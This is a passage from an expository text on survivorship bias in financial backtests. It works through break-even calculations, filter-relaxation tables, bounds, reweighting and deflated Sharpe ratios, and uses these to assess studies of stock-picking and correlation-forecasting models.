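Including the stocks that left the sample reverses the ranking only if the model that loses among survivors does better on the leavers. Its advantage on the leavers must be more than $(1-q)/q$ times the winner's lead among survivors, where $q$ is the share of stocks that leave. If 6% of stocks leave, the factor is 15.7. For a score that averages over pairs of stocks, $q$ is the share of pairs that include a leaver, which is 11.6%, and the factor falls to 7.6.

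This gives a rough test of the results of Manolakis and colleagues. The table shows how much worse than each rival their network would have to do on pairs that include a leaver to lose its lead. Errors are average squared errors in the correlations, and the network's average is about 0.03.

| Rival | Stocks | Network's lead among survivors | Deficit needed if 3% of stocks leave | Deficit needed if 6% leave |
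|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-factor model | 1,000 | 0.0039 | 0.062 | 0.030 |
| Cross-validated cleaner | 1,000 | 0.0032 | 0.051 | 0.024 |
| Analytical cleaner | 250 | 0.0008 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

The earlier takeover target, whose correlation with another stock fell to 0.15, shows how large a deficit of 0.024 is. If the cross-validated cleaner forecast 0.35, its squared error would be 0.04, and the network would have to forecast about 0.40 to do worse by 0.024. It would have to overshoot like this on average across all pairs that include a leaver. With 3% of stocks leaving instead of 6%, it would have to forecast about 0.45. That seems unlikely, though the network learned its corrections from survivors alone. Against the analytical cleaner with 250 stocks, a forecast only 0.015 higher would be enough at the 6% rate, so the filter could easily decide that comparison.

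The same arithmetic supports the main result of Ruelloux and colleagues, who keep stocks in the test after they leave the exchange. Their extension of the Average Oracle forecasts correlations among 50 stocks with a relative error of 0.247, against 0.281 for cross-validation. Only about 1.1% of the pairs include a stock that left. The way they score those pairs could reverse the ranking only if cross-validation's advantage on them were nearly 90 times the lead it has to overcome.

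Their result on fourth moments is harder to trust because a few extreme days account for much of the score. Without 2025, which had large market moves in early April, the average error drops from 3.05 to 1.78 for the ordinary sample estimate and from 1.69 to 1.03 for cross-validation, and hardly changes for the new method. The ranking stays the same. But a failed stock's final loss also falls on an extreme day, and the test records that loss as zero.

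### Random picks as a control

Some studies try to cancel the bias by comparing a model with random picks from the same data. *Using a Deep Learning Model to Simulate Human Stock Trader's Methods* (2023) tests networks that pick stocks from price charts in the US and South Korea. Its data omit delisted stocks, which the paper acknowledges can raise returns and Sharpe ratios. It therefore compares the networks with random picks held until they gain or lose a set percentage, and finds that the networks generally do better.

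Comparing a model with random picks removes only the bias in the average stock's return. In the earlier example of 1,000 stocks, keeping only survivors overstated the market's return by 1.3 points and added 9.6 points to the return on stocks that had already fallen sharply. A model that buys the fallen stocks beats random picks by 12.0 points among survivors but by 3.7 points among all 1,000 stocks. The comparison among survivors therefore still overstates the model's advantage by 8.3 points.

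A better control draws each random stock from those that looked similar to the model's pick on the decision date, for example in size, volatility and recent return. It would have to match on whatever makes the model's picks prone to fail, which the researcher may not know.

### A reversal

When two models pick their own stocks, the share of stocks that leave the sample also differs between them, which makes a reversal in their ranking much easier. Suppose each model picks 100 stocks for a year. Of model A's picks, 90 survive and return 14% on average, and 10 fail. Of model B's, 99 survive and return 8.5% on average, and one fails.

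Among survivors, A beats B by 5.5 points. With the failures included, the winner depends on how much they lost. If each failure lost 30%, which is Shumway's general figure, A averages 9.6% and B 8.1%. If each lost 55%, the Nasdaq figure, A averages 7.1% and B 7.9%.

The two models tie at a loss of 46.5%. In general, if a share $a$ of A's picks and a share $b$ of B's picks fail, and the survivors average $m_A$ and $m_B$, the break-even return on the failures is

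$$r^*=-\frac{(1-a)\,m_A-(1-b)\,m_B}{a-b}.$$

Here the numerator is 12.6% minus 8.415% and the denominator is 0.09.

The break-even value is measured from the purchase price, whereas the standard replacement values are measured from the last exchange price. The two are comparable only if the stock left the exchange at its purchase price. If the failures had already dropped 40% on the exchange, the break-even delisting return is only −10.8%, so B wins under either standard value. A delisting return of −30%, for example, brings the total loss to 58%. A full-horizon survival filter removes both the loss on the exchange and the delisting loss, so restoring only the delisting loss would still overstate A's performance.

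A flat discount can't correct the ranking, because it assumes that every strategy's return is inflated in the same proportion. Ranse advises investors to cut reported backtest returns by 20–25% when they don't know how the test handled survivorship. Applying that discount to the survivors' averages leaves A with about 11% and B with about 6.5%, so A still wins.

### Relaxing the filter in steps

The last remedy on Manolakis and colleagues' list, which they don't try, is to relax the filter and see how the results change.

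The check scores only stocks with data on at least a share $\alpha$ of the test-window dates, or $\alpha H$ days in a window of $H$ days. The researcher starts with $\alpha$ at 100%, which is the full-horizon filter, then repeats the test at, say, 95%, 80%, 50%, and finally with any data at all. For each round, the researcher should report the number of stocks, each model's score, the paired differences and the ranking. For returns, the researcher should also repeat each round with several replacement returns.

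The table does this for models A and B. A's ten failures leave at evenly spaced times, the first after 5% of the year and the last after 95%. B's one failure leaves after 45%. The last four columns show A's lead in percentage points.

| Availability requirement | Picks scored (A, B) | Failures return 0% | −30% | −55% | −100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90, 99 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 95% | 91, 99 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
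| 80% | 92, 99 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 95, 99 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.9 | −0.5 |
| Any data | 100, 100 | 4.2 | 1.5 | −0.8 | −4.8 |

A researcher who stopped at 80% would call A's lead robust. As the requirement loosens, the stocks that left latest return to the sample first. If exits are spread evenly over the window, going from 100% to 80% restores only a fifth of the missing stocks, so the check has to continue to the loosest setting.

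The intermediate rows are useful only as diagnostics. Requiring half a year of data still relies on knowing which stocks will last that long. Even requiring "any data" excludes a company that stops trading the night after the forecast. The most important row should report results for every stock eligible on the decision date.

For correlation forecasts, where a single large loss can dominate the measurement, the researcher can instead vary the weight given to pairs with few shared days.

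The researcher also has to decide whether to retrain a model each time the filter changes. Keeping the model fixed shows how the filter affects the scores, while retraining it on data selected by the same filter shows how the filter affects what the model learns. Both are worth reporting. Ruelloux and colleagues retrain in this way when they remove a filter based on past data, a minimum of $5 million in daily trading. They recalibrate their method on the larger universe of stocks and rerun 5,000 experiments on the same dates.

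A change in the ranking means little if the two models were too close to separate, so each paired difference needs a confidence interval. Overlapping test windows make that interval harder to estimate. Ruelloux and colleagues resample the trading calendar in blocks of 252 days, about a year, which keeps overlapping windows together. They report the set of methods that they can't distinguish from the best one. With 100-day estimation windows, all four methods in their main comparison stay in that set for forecasts of a portfolio's kurtosis (a measure of how often extreme returns occur), although the sample estimate's average error is more than twice the new method's.

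### Bounds and reweighting

A researcher who doesn't trust any replacement value can instead assume only a range of possible returns and calculate the best and worst cases. If the failed stocks returned between −100% and 0%, model A averaged between 2.6% and 12.6%, and model B between 7.4% and 8.4%. A's lead could be anything from −5.8 to +5.2 percentage points. This range is wider than the one in the bottom row of the table because that row assumes every failed stock had the same return, which rules out cases where A's failed stocks lost everything and B's lost nothing.

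A stock can't lose more than 100%, but a takeover bid can be at any premium, so the researcher has to choose an upper limit when takeovers are among the exits. The bounds are reliable only if that limit is high enough.

Correlations always lie between −1 and 1, so bounds on a correlation score need no such choice, but they are usually wide. If the two models forecast $f_A$ and $f_B$ and the true outcome is $c$, the difference between their squared errors is

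$$(f_A-c)^2-(f_B-c)^2=(f_A-f_B)\,(f_A+f_B-2c).$$

As $c$ runs from −1 to 1, this changes by $4\,|f_A-f_B|$. If the forecasts typically differ by 0.05 and 11.6% of pairs have no usable outcome, the average difference could vary by 0.023, which is seven times the network's lead over the cross-validated cleaner. Even if every missing correlation lay between 0 and 0.6, it could vary by 0.007, about twice the lead. Worst-case bounds are therefore likely to determine which model is better only when exits are rare or the lead is large. They can still show that a result holds whatever the missing outcomes were, which no single replacement value can.

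Inverse probability weighting gives a single answer, but that answer is correct only if surviving stocks behave like dropouts that looked the same on the decision date. Some stocks of every type must also survive. A takeover target with a 5% chance of staying listed would count 20 times if it survived, and one such stock could dominate the score.

Reweighting can make the error worse when survivors' returns differ from those of similar-looking stocks that left, as they usually do. In the example of 1,000 stocks, reweighting gives slightly more weight to the fallen stocks that survived, to stand in for those that left. These survivors had rebounded, so using them to represent stocks that went bankrupt raises the estimated average return from 8.0% to 8.1%, further from the true average of 6.7%.

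Reweighting may not change the averages for models A and B. If each of A's picks had a 90% chance of surviving and each of B's had a 99% chance, all picks within a portfolio would get the same weight, so the averages would remain 14% and 8.5%.

The researcher can also make fewer assumptions and use the survival probabilities only to group the survivors by their estimated risk of leaving, then compare the two models within each group. If A's lead shrinks as the risk rises, it may well disappear among the stocks that left. A lead that stays about the same across groups is reassuring only to the extent that the risky survivors resemble the stocks that left.

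### A published table of filters

*The Reconfiguration Premium* (Carvalho, 2026) reports results under seven different data requirements. The study measures how quickly the pattern of co-movement among US companies' shares changes from month to month, and relates this to the variance risk premium, defined here as the gap between the volatility priced into index options and the volatility of the companies' shares over the past year. The link has a test statistic of 5.40, and values above about 2 normally count as significant.

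Carvalho starts from S&P 500 companies, including some that later left the exchange. A stock stays in the data if it has returns in at least 70% of months, and a month stays if at least 80% of the stocks have returns in it. The table shows the effect of changing these two thresholds. The last column is the correlation between each version's monthly measure and the main version's.

| Data a stock needs | Data a month needs | Stocks | Months | Test statistic | Correlation with main version |
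|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 464 | 314 | 6.11 | 0.945 |
| 60% | 80% | 464 | 362 | 5.68 | 0.952 |
| 70% | 90% | 430 | 346 | 5.62 | 1.000 |
| 70% | 80% (main version) | 430 | 379 | 5.40 | 1.000 |
| 70% | 70% | 431 | 409 | 5.24 | 0.998 |
| 80% | 80% | 385 | 403 | 4.46 | 0.917 |
| 90% | 80% | 326 | 430 | 2.44 | 0.833 |

The result is significant in every row. Carvalho points out that the main version doesn't have the highest statistic, which is a fair response to the suspicion that the thresholds were chosen to suit the result.

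The filter still matters. With the monthly threshold held at 80%, the statistic falls from 5.68 to 2.44 as the requirement on stocks tightens. Carvalho attributes the fall to the smaller number of stocks, which makes the measure less accurate. This is plausible, but the remaining 326 stocks also have longer records, and the table can't separate the two effects. Repeating the analysis on random sets of 326 stocks from the main 430 would show how much of the fall comes from having fewer stocks.

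The table also provides little evidence about companies that disappeared. Even the loosest version requires data for 60% of the months, or roughly two decades. Only eight of the 430 stocks in the main version stop before the final month, six of them during 2025, the last year. Carvalho acknowledges that the data favour survivors. The calculation doesn't need such long records, because it compares successive 12-month windows. A company that was listed for eight years and then failed could have been included in 85 of them. Lowering the threshold to 10% or 20% would have tested survivorship much better.

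Carvalho's table covers a single relationship and doesn't rank models. Few studies appear to have run the same learned models with and without delisted stocks. Shen's valid and invalid universes of Chinese shares come closest, but only the valid one selects for company size, so a difference between them may not come from survival alone.

### Where a stable ranking proves little

Gencay shows that the choice of stocks can change which strategy looks best even without survivorship bias. The test compares momentum with two other simple strategies, buying recent losers (reversal) and buying low-volatility stocks. It scores each strategy by its deflated Sharpe ratio, which runs from 0 to 1 and needs to reach about 0.95 to count as evidence of skill.

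| Version of the test | Best strategy | Its score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 most heavily traded stocks | Reversal | 0.25 |
| Top 100 | Momentum | 0.62 |
| Top 300 | Reversal | 0.25 |
| Top 200, half the trading costs | Reversal | 0.46 |
| Top 200, double the trading costs | Momentum | 0.14 |

The winner changes with the number of stocks and the assumed costs. None of the strategies comes close to 0.95, so these changes mostly reorder strategies with no detectable skill. A researcher who reported only the top 100 stocks could still have presented momentum as the most promising of the three.

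All five versions draw on the same current list, which contains almost no delisted companies, so even an identical ranking in every row would have shown nothing about survivorship. The test of Kakushadze and Yu has the same limitation, because no filter setting can bring back a company that Yahoo Finance had already dropped. Relaxing the filter in *Using a Deep Learning Model to Simulate Human Stock Trader's Methods* cannot bring back such companies either.

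The easiest way to detect the problem is to count the stocks at each step. At the historical exit rate, about a third of a typical set of US shares would disappear over five years, though fewer among large companies. If removing the filter from a five-year test adds only a handful of stocks, the database probably never contained the rest of those that disappeared.

Running many versions also creates an opportunity to pick the most flattering one. Gencay uses a formula for the best Sharpe ratio that luck alone would be expected to produce among $N$ unrelated strategies with no skill:

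$$SR_0=\sqrt{V}\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac1N\right)+\gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac1{Ne}\right)\right].$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the strategies' Sharpe ratios, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, and $\gamma$ is a constant, about 0.577. Five availability requirements and four replacement returns make 20 versions of a test. With $N=20$, the term in brackets is 1.9, so the best version's Sharpe ratio would be expected to be 1.9 standard deviations above zero by luck.

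This overstates the danger for filters, because versions that share most of their stocks and dates give similar results. All seven versions of Carvalho's measure have a correlation of at least 0.83 with the main one. The formula fits better when the versions differ substantially, as they did when Gencay had a language model propose 100 trading strategies. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 over the period used to choose it. After 102 recorded trials, the level to beat was 1.21, and the strategy's deflated score was 0.86, below the required 0.95. Over the next four years, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18.

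In Gencay's approach, a hypothesis fixed in advance faces almost no penalty for multiple trials, because it counts as a single trial. The same applies to filters if a researcher names the main universe and replacement return before seeing any results, and then publishes the whole grid. Trying more settings then can't improve the headline result. Gencay's software also records every strategy it evaluates, so the number of trials doesn't depend on the researcher's memory. A log of every filter tried would provide the same kind of record for the choice of stocks.
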